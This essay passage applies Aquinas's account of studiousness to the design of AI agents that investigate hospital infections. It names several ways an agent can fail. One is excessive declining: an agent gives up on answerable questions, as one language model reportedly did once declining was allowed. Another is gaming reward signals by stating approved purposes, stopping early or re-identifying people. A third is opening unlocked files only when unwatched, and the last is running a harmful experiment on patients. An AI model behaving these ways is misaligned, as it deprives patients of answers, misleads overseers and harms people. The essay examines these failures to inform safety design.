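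Each requirement needs a measurable sign of success, and training on that sign can teach an agent to produce it without meeting the requirement. An agent that has to state a purpose may learn to state the ones people approve. If designers reward short searches, it may stop before it has the answer and still sound certain. If they reward it for admitting ignorance, it may give up on questions it could have answered, as one language model did when told that declining was acceptable. If they reward it for using fewer names, it may identify people from their work shifts instead.

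Rusnak and Seals give a human example of the same problem, a donor who gives a large sum to charity to win admiration. Someone who sees only the cheque can't tell him from a generous man without also seeing what he does when nobody will find out. Ghasemi and Crowley's tests apply this idea to machines. A researcher could build a simulated hospital, leave the staff health files unlocked by apparent mistake, and vary how useful the files are and whether the agent has any sign of being watched. If the agent opens the files only when they are useful and nobody seems to be watching, it has learned to avoid getting caught.

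Such a test can show that a disposition is missing, but passing it doesn't prove that the agent has the disposition, because the real hospital may differ from the simulation in a way that matters. The most secure requirements are therefore those that need no cooperation from the agent. A hospital can replace names with codes before the agent sees a record, and can check who opened which file without relying on the agent's account. Nobody can enforce or check the purpose of a search in this way, because a purpose is part of how the agent decides what to do.

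### Who chooses the purpose

Suppose the hospital's managers fear a lawsuit and change the purpose of the inquiry to finding evidence that the hospital isn't to blame. The agent could still meet all six requirements. It could read only permitted files, use no names, ignore the gene, admit its uncertainty, and stop as soon as the lawyers had what they needed, even if no one had yet learned why the patients were ill.

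Aquinas would say the managers' inquiry is directed to the wrong end, because they want the truth only where it suits them. A reader who sets aside his theology can still apply the weaker demand, that inquirers consider how their inquiry affects other people and change course if necessary. The managers don't meet this demand, because their search leaves patients in danger that a fuller search could have removed. But an agent that works for the managers can act on the demand only if someone with authority over the agent has built it in.

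That someone is usually the developer. OpenAI sets the boundaries in its Spec, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This arrangement could protect the patients from the managers, but it also gives a company considerable influence over which inquiries are acceptable in hospitals, schools and courts. Xu warns that capitalists and technocratic elites can use AI for their own purposes. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world are publishing such documents, but little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

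Before medical researchers experiment on patients, they usually have to explain their purpose to an ethics committee that doesn't share their interest in the result. A hospital could ask a similar committee, including patients and staff, to approve the purposes for which agents may search its records. The committee couldn't review every search, but it could approve kinds of search and inspect a sample. It would sometimes make mistakes. It would also slow down urgent inquiries, so it would work best if it approved common purposes in advance.

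### What Aquinas adds to safety engineering

An engineer could arrive at most of the requirements without reading Aquinas. Computer security has the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its work requires. European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to keep no more than that purpose needs. Decision theory supplies a rule for when to stop searching, and statisticians have long asked forecasters to be honest about their uncertainty.

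On Aquinas's account, these rules belong together because each corrects a way the desire to know can go wrong. He would require a purpose even when the agent reads about a gene, whereas data protection law requires one only when the data concern people. Access controls usually treat a request the same way all day, but for Aquinas an inquiry can become wrong once something more urgent comes up. An engineer who applied this would have the agent review its purpose during a long search as well as at the start.

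Aquinas also treats too little inquiry as a fault. Most security rules are meant to prevent access, so an agent that reads nothing satisfies them. If the hospital agent had answered "cannot tell" without looking up the strains, no access control or privacy audit would have detected a problem, and more patients would have fallen ill. A test based on studiousness would include permitted records that the agent ought to open, and the agent would lose marks for not opening them.

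In other respects safety engineering goes further than Aquinas, whose list leaves out cruel methods and most unintended harm. In its Spec, OpenAI asks models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and engineers routinely list the ways a new system could hurt someone before they switch it on. The hospital agent needs that rule as well as the other six. Without it, the agent might test whether the new cleaners caused the infections by sending them to a second ward and seeing whether patients there fell ill.
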